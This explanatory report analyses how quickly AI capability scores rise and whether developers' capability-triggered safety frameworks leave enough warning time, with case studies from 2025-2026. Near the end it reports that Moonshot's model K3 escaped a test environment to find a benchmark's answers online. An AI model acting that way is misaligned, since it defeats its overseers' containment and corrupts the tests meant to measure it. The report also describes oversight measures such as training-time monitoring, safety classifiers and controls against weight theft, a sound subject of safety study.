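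Results on other kinds of test are mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published data and found that scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from this and other work that well-chosen metrics reduce this irregularity but don't eliminate it.

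Scores that rise irregularly can still be predictable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to forecast scores on 66 tasks from a model's earlier results and its losses on individual tokens. Its forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves. Even the larger error is small for most purposes, but an average over 66 tasks can be low when a few forecasts are far off, and a sudden new ability would cause a large miss.

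### A jump with model size and a jump over time

The emergence debate is mostly about graphs with model size or training compute on the horizontal axis. Earlier sections measure transition lengths in calendar time, and the same scores can rise steeply on one kind of graph and gradually on the other.

Scores on a benchmark can rise sharply with model size but slowly over time, as they did on MMLU. Of the four versions of GPT-3, only the largest scored clearly above chance, which made MMLU a leading example of an emergent ability. That jump covered only about a quarter of the range between floor and ceiling, and it took no calendar time because OpenAI had trained all four versions by the time MMLU appeared. MMLU's transition took 40 to 58 months, one of the longest on record.

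Growth rates can be used to convert roughly between the two axes. The largest GPT-3 used about 13 times as much training compute as the next largest. If developers increase training compute 4.5-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues' figures imply, they would take about 21 months to cross that gap. Better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given ability about sixfold a year, shorten this to nine or ten months. A jump that looks instantaneous on a graph of model sizes can therefore take most of a year or longer at the frontier.

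The model size at which an ability appears also changes with training. Du and colleagues note that Meta's LLaMA-13B outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because it had more training text and better filtering. A claim such as "this ability needs 175 billion parameters" is therefore true only for a particular training method at a particular time.

Sharp rises over calendar time have causes that a graph of model sizes doesn't show. A long gap between releases can make steady progress look like one large step. On ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's announced results went from 18% to 76% in three months, but publicly available models released over the following year had scores across most of that range. New tools can also cause a sharp rise, as when GPT-4's score on SWE-bench went from 1.3% to 12.5% with no change to the model. A new training method can raise scores without making the model larger.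 DeepSeek's R1 has as many parameters as V3, so the rise from V3's four steps to R1's 100 would appear as a vertical line on a graph of performance against model size.

To separate these causes, testers can run the older model with the new tools and score any models released in between, including smaller or cheaper ones. If the older model also does well with the tools, it already had the ability before anyone measured it. If the intermediate models' scores fill the gap, the jump came from the release schedule. A gap that remains after both checks is worth examining more closely.

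### Testing a particular rise

Suppose an older model completes 2% of a set of 20-step tasks and its successor completes 60%. The natural first check is to give partial credit for each correct step. If all-or-nothing scoring explains the rise and all steps are about equally hard, accuracy per step should be about 82% for the older model and 97% for the newer one, since 0.82²⁰ is about 2% and 0.97²⁰ is a little under 60%.

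An average over steps can also hide a real jump. Suppose both models get 19 of the steps right 99% of the time, but the remaining step needs a skill that the older model lacks. The older model succeeds at that step 2% of the time and the newer one 73%. Their overall success rates are again about 2% and 60%, but average accuracy per step rises only from 94% to 98%. Comparing the two measures reveals the missing skill, because a model with 94% accuracy on every step should complete about 30% of the tasks, and the older one completes only 2%.

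Partial credit also has to follow the structure of the task. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, point out that if the correct sum is 21, the answers 22 and 11 have the same token edit distance because each has one wrong digit, although 22 is much closer in value. A measure that gives credit for the wrong kind of closeness can rise smoothly while a model learns nothing useful about addition.

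The probability a model assigns to the correct answer can rise before the model gets any answers right. This probability should be plotted on a logarithmic scale, because a hundredfold improvement from 0.01% to 1% would be barely visible on an ordinary graph. If the logarithm rises steadily across older models and accuracy then jumps, the scoring rule is the likely cause of the jump. Ability probably did rise suddenly if the logarithm is also flat before jumping. On multiple-choice tests, the probabilities of the wrong options should be plotted too, since they can rise along with that of the right one.

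Developers of closed models often don't reveal these probabilities. Reasoning models pose a further problem because their final answer depends on a long chain of text that differs between attempts. Testers can instead estimate the probability by running the model many times and counting successes. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, its true success rate is probably below 3%, and 10,000 failures would put it below 0.03%. A score of zero on a small test is therefore weak evidence that an ability is absent.

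Repeated attempts also show how the older model's 2% is spread over the tasks. If it has a 2% chance on every task, it will solve about 87% of them at least once in 100 attempts each, and the newer model has mainly become more reliable. If the older model always solves the same 2% and never solves the rest, extra attempts won't help, and the newer model can do something the older one almost certainly could not. As with the search for broken items, this works only if the answers are hard to guess.

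Testers can then use results for individual items to identify what changed. If each model attempts every item 20 times, a general improvement shows up as many small gains, such as from 4 successes to 9 on one item and from 11 to 16 on another, while a new skill shows up as a group of items that go from 0 successes to nearly 20. If most of the items in that group require reading a diagram, for example, testers can write a separate test of diagram reading and give it to both models.

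This comes close to Lubana and colleagues' stricter definition of emergence. They require that a model improve sharply on one task, that it improve on several others at the same time, and that there be evidence it has learned some structure the tasks share. In their experiments with an artificial language, scores on several narrow tasks began to rise together once a model had learned the grammar and the rules about which words can go together. Outsiders can check the first two conditions on a commercial model if they have results for each item. Checking the third usually requires access to the model's internals or to versions saved during training, which only the developer has.

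## How to work out the warning time a safety trigger gives

A capability trigger is a rule that a safety measure must be in place once a model shows, or is about to show, a named capability. The rule works only if a developer can notice the capability, test for it and build the safeguard before models become dangerous. The length of the transition limits the time available for these steps.

### What the triggers measure and what must follow

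OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. Its thresholds describe what a model could do or help someone do, so no single score corresponds to them. In biology, a model counts as "High" if it meaningfully helps people with basic technical training create a known threat, and as "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI therefore runs automated tests of related skills and chooses an "indicative threshold" for each, a score suggesting the model may have reached the real threshold. An internal committee reviews the results and can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory work, before it decides.

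OpenAI runs these tests before each deployment that could plausibly reach a new threshold, rather than at fixed intervals. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development, and OpenAI has committed to halt development until it has specified those safeguards. The framework sets no numerical safety margin, but OpenAI has to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even without a formal finding.

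OpenAI plans to revise these rules. In August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an unreleased model called Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the framework would bring together safeguards for training and deployment. The company now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which its stronger models use tools, and aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. This monitoring looks for dangerous actions, so it complements capability tests but does not replace them.

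Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed in the first version, from 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed deployment only if a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds or the required safeguards were ready.

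In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers pause and others don't, the least careful ones set the pace. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic promises to delay highly capable models only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, though it remains free to pause in others.

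Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

The wording of a threshold can reduce the warning time it gives. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from AI doing the research. The company counts a doubling it can "observe or expect", so it doesn't have to wait until the faster pace shows in the data. In July 2026 it added that the threshold is not met if help from AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes.

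OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement can be reached in two ways. The first is a research agent better than any human scientist. The second is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustained for several months. If "several" means three, about three generations of models would arrive before the second condition was met.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets an alert threshold for each dangerous capability level. The alert is meant to go off early enough that a model doesn't reach the level before the next round of tests. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks developers to include a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable, to estimate when they will exceed the highest risk tier they have reached, and to update the reports on their most capable models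 at least every six months.

Anthropic's first policy set its margin as a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra training compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, so effective compute grows about 27-fold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer would be used up in six and a half months. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI-1, models would climb from 20% to just over 50% in that time.

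Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy changes that one set of its tests had not been designed to establish the buffer. The company thought the risk was small while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

### The sum

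The time left when a safeguard is ready is

time left = W − E − T − D − B

W is the warning time, from the first detectable sign of the capability to the danger level. E is the interval between tests, T is the time the tests take, D is the time to decide what to do, and B is the time to build the safeguard. Counting all of E assumes the worst case, in which the sign appears just after a round of tests. On average, developers would lose half of that interval.

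If the score follows a logistic curve, the warning time W depends only on the transition length L and the scores at the first sign and the danger level. The climb from 20% to 50% of the range takes ln 4 / (2 ln 9), or 32%, of L. That is 3.8 months for a one-year transition and 11.4 months for a three-year transition.

| First sign, as a share of the range | Months to 50%, one-year transition | 18-month transition | Three-year transition |
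|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 | 18.8 | 37.6 |
| 5% | 8.0 | 12.1 | 24.1 |
| 10% | 6.0 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 3.5 | 6.9 |

Suppose a developer tests every three months, each round takes a month, and the lowest score that would cause concern is 20%. Testing can then use up to four months of the warning time, which is 3.8 months for a one-year transition and 11.4 months for a three-year one. If testing takes the full four months, the decision two weeks, and the safeguard six months to build, the safeguard is ready 6.7 months late in the one-year case and 0.9 months early in the three-year case. Testing every six months could delay it by another three months in both cases.

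The one-month allowance for testing is realistic because OpenAI took about three and a half weeks to go from its first warning about Astra to a firm rating of Critical (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

The danger level is the least certain input, because no study establishes which benchmark score corresponds to a real ability to cause harm. In the one-year case, a first sign at 20% of the range gives a month and a half of warning if models become dangerous at 30% instead of 50%, and seven and a half months if they become dangerous only at 80%.

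A late safeguard doesn't always lead to harm, because the developer can delay the model's release. If the danger comes from public use and the safeguard is 6.7 months late, the developer must hold the model back for 6.7 months. Delaying the release doesn't help with dangers that exist as soon as the model does, such as theft of the model or harmful actions during its training. It also doesn't help if another developer releases an equally capable model without the safeguard.

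The formula treats progress as continuous, but scores rise only when a new model arrives. If the transition takes one year and a model scores 20%, the next model, arriving four months later, should score about 52%. A developer that tests every model before release would see the first sign in one model and the danger level in the next. If the transition takes three years, the second model would score only 29%, so the developer would get at least one more warning.

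### Signs that appear before the score rises

In the table, moving the first sign from 20% to 1% more than triples the warning time, but testers need different methods to detect a sign that early.

The simplest way to detect a low success rate is to have the model attempt each task many times. With 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks, a model with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt should solve about 39 of the tasks at least once. On a logistic curve that takes a year to rise from 10% to 90%, the success rate reaches 0.5% more than 14 months before it reaches 50%.

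Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. If the single-attempt score followed a logistic curve as long as HumanEval's 35-month transition, it would take about 14 months to rise from 28.8% to 70.2%, so testing with a hundred attempts could show roughly that far ahead.

Some capabilities are dangerous even if the model succeeds in only one of a hundred attempts. For example, an attacker who can automatically check whether an exploit works can run the model until it produces one that does. A trigger based on single-attempt scores would then go off too late, however often the developer tests.

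Developers don't always use these methods. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its tests lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it believed it had not missed much. OpenAI treats each round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It also tests versions of its models that almost never refuse dangerous requests, so that it doesn't mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

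A second method is to train the model briefly on the task before testing it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues found that this makes an ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would, and in smaller models still when they used more examples. By fitting a curve to this shift, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability without this extra training.

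Developers quadruple training compute in about 11 months. Algorithms also improve, so models make the progress expected from four times the compute in about five months. This method therefore gives roughly five months' notice. It also requires examples of the task, which may be scarce or dangerous to collect when the task is part of making a weapon.

Easier versions of a task can also give early warning. OpenAI divides its tests on biological weapons into five stages, from the first idea to release. If the stages are independent, a model that succeeds at each one half the time gets through all five about 3% of the time, so scores for individual stages rise well before complete successes do. But the tests must include the hardest stage, because if the model always fails at one laboratory step, high scores on the others are little help in predicting when it will succeed overall.

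Trends across many benchmarks help when a new test has few results. The combined ability score of Ho and colleagues explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, more than most single benchmarks did. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, so a close fit was more likely to arise by chance.

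This approach works less well when a benchmark has few scores. Predictions from Ho and colleagues' model explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, but 71% when the cut-off was lowered to 25. New tests of dangerous skills, where the approach would be most useful, usually have far fewer scores than that. General ability also can't reveal a skill that one developer has trained for specifically, such as finding security flaws.

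### How well forecasts have done

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI tested how well the scores of models trained with less compute predict the scores of models trained with up to ten times more. The predictions were off by 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language tasks, and by 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks.

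A dangerous capability is more like a single task than an average over many. In a one-year transition, the score rises by about six points a month at 20% and nine points a month at 50%, so an 18-point error shifts the forecast date by two to three months, which is most of the 3.8-month warning. In a three-year transition, the same error shifts the date by six to nine months, and the warning is 11.4 months.

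A forecast based on the average of all models lags behind the best ones, which set off a trigger. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead estimates a capability boundary, a score that only a small share of models exceed at a given level of compute. It compares four ways of drawing the boundary: a single constant score for all levels of compute, a separate constant for each range of compute, an S-shaped curve, and a more flexible curve that can only rise. The single constant is a useful check because a forecast that uses compute should at least beat one that doesn't.

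The S-shaped version fits the lower limit, upper limit and steepness to the data. This suits a benchmark whose ceiling is below 100%, but if all the scores are near the floor, they give almost no information about the upper limit.

Forecasts of general ability have done better, though they missed the largest recent change. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models' abilities up to September 2024, a date they chose as a hard case, and checked its predictions for the following year. The predictions were slightly too low because the first reasoning models arrived that month. Scores on a single benchmark can jump much more than general ability, as they did on ARC-AGI-1 when OpenAI announced o3.

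Even if the trend continues unchanged, a long-range forecast is imprecise. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend to October 2028 and forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that interval is more than three doublings above the bottom, which is over a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

### Why scores near the floor don't reveal the midpoint

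The midpoint of an S-curve is where growth changes from speeding up to slowing down. Someone who knew its date early could work out when models will reach the danger level. But the start of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, whatever happens later. Well before the midpoint m, a logistic curve with upper limit S and growth rate k is approximately

S · e^(k(t − m)) = (S · e^(−km)) · e^(kt)

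Early data determine k and the product in brackets, but not the upper limit S and the midpoint m separately. Doubling S and moving m later by one doubling time gives almost the same early curve. If a quantity doubles every seven months, two curves can look almost the same early on even though one has an upper limit about a thousand times higher and a midpoint nearly six years later.

This is a practical problem because METR's time horizons have no known upper limit. METR found that these horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also fitted an S-curve, which put the midpoint far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's data for 15 leading models and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, already in the past (*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, 2026).

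Part of the disagreement comes from how each group measures errors. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so being off by a factor of two counts the same for an early model as for a recent one. Ge and colleagues minimise squared errors in the time horizon itself, so a 10% error on a two-hour horizon (12 minutes) counts 36 times as much as a 100% error on a two-minute horizon. Their curve therefore follows the newest models closely, which had been improving in a nearly straight line since late 2024. By this measure their S-curve fits much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340, but METR's curve was not designed to minimise that error.

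A second model also gives a reason to expect a slowdown. It treats a time horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for the base language model and one for reasoning. When the first curve levels off, the second keeps the time horizon growing, so overall growth can look exponential as long as new technologies keep arriving. The estimated midpoints are November 2024 for the language model curve and June 2026 for the reasoning curve. The resulting projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then falls below it.

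Ge and colleagues accept that data alone can't rule out either view, and say they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not make their own forecast. They are right that such forecasts are fragile, but later results count against the slowdown. The simple version of the S-curve has its midpoint in June 2025. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its midpoint, so this version implies that time horizons would never exceed twice their June 2025 level. GPT-5 came out two months later, and by February 2026 the best model scored six ECI points higher than GPT-5. At the usual conversion, that is slightly more than one further doubling of time horizons. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ran to October 2026, found that progress had accelerated. Both comparisons are indirect, because they use general ability instead of time horizons.

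On an ordinary benchmark the upper limit is roughly known, but the growth rate is still hard to estimate from scores near zero. Suppose the best model solves one of 200 items, and six months later a new one solves two. A logistic curve through those two scores reaches 50% after another 39 months. If the second model had solved four items, the curve would reach 50% after another 17 months. If it had solved only one, there would be no growth to extrapolate. Chance alone could easily produce any of these three scores.

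Repeated attempts reduce this uncertainty by measuring small success rates more precisely. But more attempts on the same 200 items don't show how many items are faulty, or whether the hardest ones need a skill that models don't yet have.

### Detecting a change of pace

All the calculations so far assume a steady pace of progress. If the pace doubles, warning times halve, so a developer would want to notice the change quickly. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting such changes on artificial data. They made the ability of invented models suddenly rise faster from a chosen date and generated the resulting scores. The method raised an alarm if the line it fitted to the best models became steep enough after the bend.

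The detection time of two to three months for a doubled pace assumes moderate noise in the scores. Noise made the most difference, and raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration mattered little, and a fourfold speed-up was detected only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one.

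The method's false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period observed. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the pace has doubled, and that the method always detects a doubling. At the average rate, 100 such situations would produce 10 true alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate and combining it with other evidence.

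An alarm that takes two to three months is also slow compared with the climb from 20% to 50%. If the pace doubles just as models reach 20% on what would have been a one-year transition, they reach 50% less than two months later, usually before the alarm. On what would have been a three-year transition, the same climb would take 5.7 months at the doubled pace, and the alarm would come about halfway through.

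### Which changes gain the most time

A developer can react to an earlier sign, test more often, or build the safeguard before it is needed. The table shows the effect of each change on the earlier example, where tests run every three months and take a month, deciding takes two weeks, and building the safeguard takes six months. A safeguard built in advance is assumed to take two weeks to switch on. Negative numbers mean the safeguard comes too late.

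| Change | Time left, one-year transition | Time left, three-year transition |
|---|---|---|
| None (first sign at 20%) | −6.7 months | 0.9 months |
| Test every month | −4.7 | 2.9 |
| React at 5% instead of 20% | −2.5 | 13.6 |
| Build the safeguard in advance | −1.2 | 6.4 |
| React at 10%, test monthly and build in advance | 3.0 | 15.0 |

An earlier sign gains the most time when transitions are long, because the gain grows with the length of the transition. Building in advance always gains five and a half months, so it is the most valuable single change when transitions are short, though no single change is enough in the one-year case.

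Lower thresholds cause more false alarms. On a test of 100 items, a model with a true success rate of 2% will score 5% or more about one time in twenty. False alarms are a bigger problem on multiple-choice tests, because models can guess the answers. On GPQA Diamond, 5% of the range is a score of 28.5%, only 3.5 points above guessing, and chance alone gives a standard error of about three points. A low threshold therefore needs a test whose answers are hard to guess, with many items or many attempts.

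A related approach is to act once testers can no longer rule out a capability, without waiting for proof of it. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to establish and relied on more subjective judgment than it would like. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This avoids arguments about where the threshold lies, but developers can more easily make such a commitment for a report than for a safeguard that delays a product.

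Testing more often can make the tests less thorough. Anthropic originally tested every three months and once finished three days late because its teams wanted more time to draw out the model's full ability. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams put frequency ahead of thoroughness. OpenAI's combination of quick automated tests and occasional in-depth studies is one way to avoid this problem. The quick tests can run on many versions of a model during training, and an in-depth study is needed only when a quick test gives a worrying result. How much time this saves depends on how well the quick tests predict the results of the in-depth studies.

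Safeguards built in advance cost money even if the danger arrives late or never. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the model activity it watches. A developer may also prepare for the wrong danger, since it has to design the safeguard before seeing the model. This is less of a problem for general measures, which are useful against many threats. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes several: isolated computing environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model internally, and protection against misuse after release.

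A developer can use an intermediate threshold to decide when to start building safeguards. OpenAI uses its High level for self-improvement this way. A model reaches that level when its effect is like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. By then, OpenAI expects to have made significant progress on the security and safety work that the Critical level will require. This helps only if the two levels are far enough apart. If building takes six months, and testing and deciding take another four and a half, models must reach the first level at least ten and a half months before the second. On a one-year transition with the danger level at 50%, the first level would have to be at about 2% of the range.

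## Whether the warning time has been enough

The calculations above use assumed times for testing, deciding and building. Since 2025, several developers have reached a real threshold or been unable to rule out that they had, and the dates of those cases provide a rough check on the calculations. In two biological cases from 2025, safeguards were in force on the day the model was released. The 2026 cases are less reassuring, because hacking scores rose very quickly and some of the dangers arise before release.

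| Case | First warning | Evidence | Decision | Safeguard in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons (Claude Opus 4) | February 2025, with the previous model | Danger not ruled out | By 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025, at release |
| OpenAI, biology (ChatGPT agent) | Earlier models "on the cusp", no date given | Mixed test results | By 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025, at release |
| OpenAI, hacking (Astra) | August 2026 | Critical level not ruled out | Critical rating about 3½ weeks after the first warning | Monitoring during development, described in August 2026 |
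| Moonshot, hacking (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | No formal warning | 33.3% for the previous model, 90.5% for the new one without the safeguard | By 23 October 2026 | 23 October 2026, at release |
| Anthropic, AI-accelerated research | August 2026 | Speed-up of slightly less than two | 10 November 2026 | No date announced |

The last column shows only whether a safeguard was on time, and says nothing about how well it worked.

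### Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4

In early 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could give a certain level of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The rule also applied if the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below that level. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, it judged that the model didn't need these protections but said that models in the near future might.

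Anthropic decided to start putting its AI Safety Level 3 protections in place before any model required them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It announced the protections on 22 May (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025), and Claude Opus 4 was the first model it released under them.

The two releases were 87 days apart. If the work started only with the first release, it took less than half of the six months assumed in the earlier example. The work may have started sooner, because the package was large. It included classifiers, smaller AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of content about these weapons. It also included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model.

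One of these controls limits how fast data can leave the company's secure computers. The weights fill a very large file, so a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft. Anthropic called this control preliminary, and it expected to tighten the limits over time.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections before it had determined whether the model needed them, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that it didn't. The company released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the weaker ASL-2 standard (Anthropic), so it wasn't applying the stronger standard to every new model.

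Anthropic identified the risk one release early and built safeguards for it. It then applied them without having established that the model was dangerous, because the policy it had written in advance required them by default when test results were inconclusive. If the policy had required proof of danger, Anthropic could have released the model on the same results with no extra protection.

### OpenAI's first "High" biological rating

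On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can search the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. It was the first OpenAI product with a "High" rating for biological risk (Fortune (2025)). OpenAI could no longer justify the release by arguing that the product was incapable of serious biological harm, so its case depended on safeguards.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI still treated the agent as High capability in biology because its earlier models were already "on the cusp" and because gains that each look minor can together cross the threshold.

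Suppose each of six releases scores 5 points higher than the last on a test where the difference between two models has a standard error of 5 points. No single gain would be distinguishable from chance, but together they add up to 30 points. If a developer compared each model only with its predecessor, its models could cross a threshold without it ever seeing a significant change.

OpenAI's tests disagreed about how close the agent was to expert level.

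| Test | Human baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments, 350 questions | 40%, average human | All models above the baseline, including GPT-4o |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 42%, median expert; 54%, expert consensus | All models below both |
| Knowledge that normally comes from hands-on work | 63%, 80th-percentile PhD expert; 80%, expert consensus | All models between the two |

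The virology test could no longer show that a model was below the human baseline. GPT-4o first came out in May 2024, 14 months before the High rating, and ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. The protocol test left only a little room to argue that the agent lacked an expert's skill. OpenAI had measured o3 at 43% on it, just above the median expert. The score fell below the expert median after OpenAI did more to exclude answers that the model could have found online.

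SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard questions that needed a thorough search of the scientific literature. The agent answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse dangerous requests. They thought it would greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but that beginners would still need practical skills and judgment. Some of its mistakes could have made a semi-experienced person waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

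*Risky Business*, by the biosecurity organisation NTI, praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. The decision shows some foresight, because OpenAI looked at the accumulated gains instead of waiting for one decisive result. It was also partly a default, since the tests could neither establish nor rule out the danger. It is unclear how much warning OpenAI had, because the company doesn't say when its models reached the cusp. If o3 was one of those models, the warning came at least three months before the rating.

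### Hacking tests that ran out

In July 2025, hacking tests could still show that a model was below the threshold. OpenAI asked its models to break into a simulated network of a small online shop. Even with hints, they succeeded only when the testers supplied part of the attack code. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent below the High threshold for hacking.

The company had also replaced its set of more than 100 hacking puzzles with a harder set, on which models scored 30–50% lower. It reran o3 and o4-mini on the new puzzles so that the change in difficulty wouldn't look like a loss of ability.

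Thirteen months later, OpenAI couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical. By then, models had largely saturated the public tests, including Cybench, where they scored close to 100% in February 2026.

David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, his team considered those tests "useless" (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). Slater's company sells its own attack testing, so he has an interest in playing down the public benchmarks, but the Cybench scores support him.

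US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing frontier models. Even if they met the deadline, their process came at least seven months after Slater's team gave up on the public tests.

A high score on an easy test shows a model's minimum ability, but not how much more it has. When models failed to break into the simulated shop, OpenAI had evidence that they were below High. Solving every available exercise gives no such evidence of an upper limit. OpenAI's first decision about Astra therefore triggered precautions by default. That decision seems to have been correct, since OpenAI later gave the model a firm Critical rating. Waiting for that rating would have delayed the precautions by most of a month.

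Hacking ability remained a concern in publicly available models. In August 2026, OpenAI treated two new versions of GPT-5.6 as High in both hacking and biology. One of them was the new default for free ChatGPT users.

### A jump within one model generation

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training its earlier model, K3, much further. In the company's tests of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, and a version of K3.1 Pro with cyberattack material in its training data solved 90.5%. Moonshot removed that material from the training data for the version it released on 23 October 2026, which solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

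If the score follows a logistic curve between 0% and 100%, going from 33.3% to 90.5% takes 67% of the time needed to go from 10% to 90%, and the smaller step to 81% takes 49%. On a benchmark where the 10% to 90% transition takes a year, these steps correspond to about eight and six months of steady progress. K3 scored below 50% and its successor scored far above it, so a developer that waited for a score of 50% before starting to build a safeguard would have found the finished successor already well past that mark.

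Removing the material reduced the gain in percentage points by about a sixth and doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

Whether the safeguard was enough depends on what it had to achieve. Moonshot said it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test. The safeguard lowered K3.1 Pro's score from 90.5% to 81%, below V4.1-Flash's, so Moonshot met its goal. But if models become dangerous at a score of 50% or 70%, the safeguard didn't prevent the danger.

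AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) says the decision came amid growing fear of AI-powered hacking. Moonshot had also seen a sign of trouble in its own model K3, which had escaped a test environment in August to look for a benchmark's answers online. A developer normally has to choose what to leave out of training before it can test the finished model, so the choice requires some foresight. Leaving skills out is also one of the few safeguards that remain in an open model after people download it, although they could try to train the missing skills back in.

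### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's case from November 2026 concerns the speed of its own research and its threshold, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, whether observed or expected. The documents Anthropic published that year show how its judgment changed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | Date of the models that the August risk report assesses |
| August | Anthropic reports that leading indicators show a speed-up of less than two |
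| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may notice an acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened to it, and that it may "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the August report |
| 9 November | Anthropic judges that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, doesn't meet the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
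| 10 November | It states that it has met the threshold, based on expected progress |

The first warning to investors was in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that US companies file before selling shares to the public. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) compares the original with its two amendments. In the second amendment, Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". This doesn't contradict the judgment about Mythos 5.2 from the day before, because that judgment was about what a single model can do, while the decision was about how fast the whole series is improving.

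A rule based on expectations makes sense here because benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them. By the time several new models show faster progress, the faster research has already happened.

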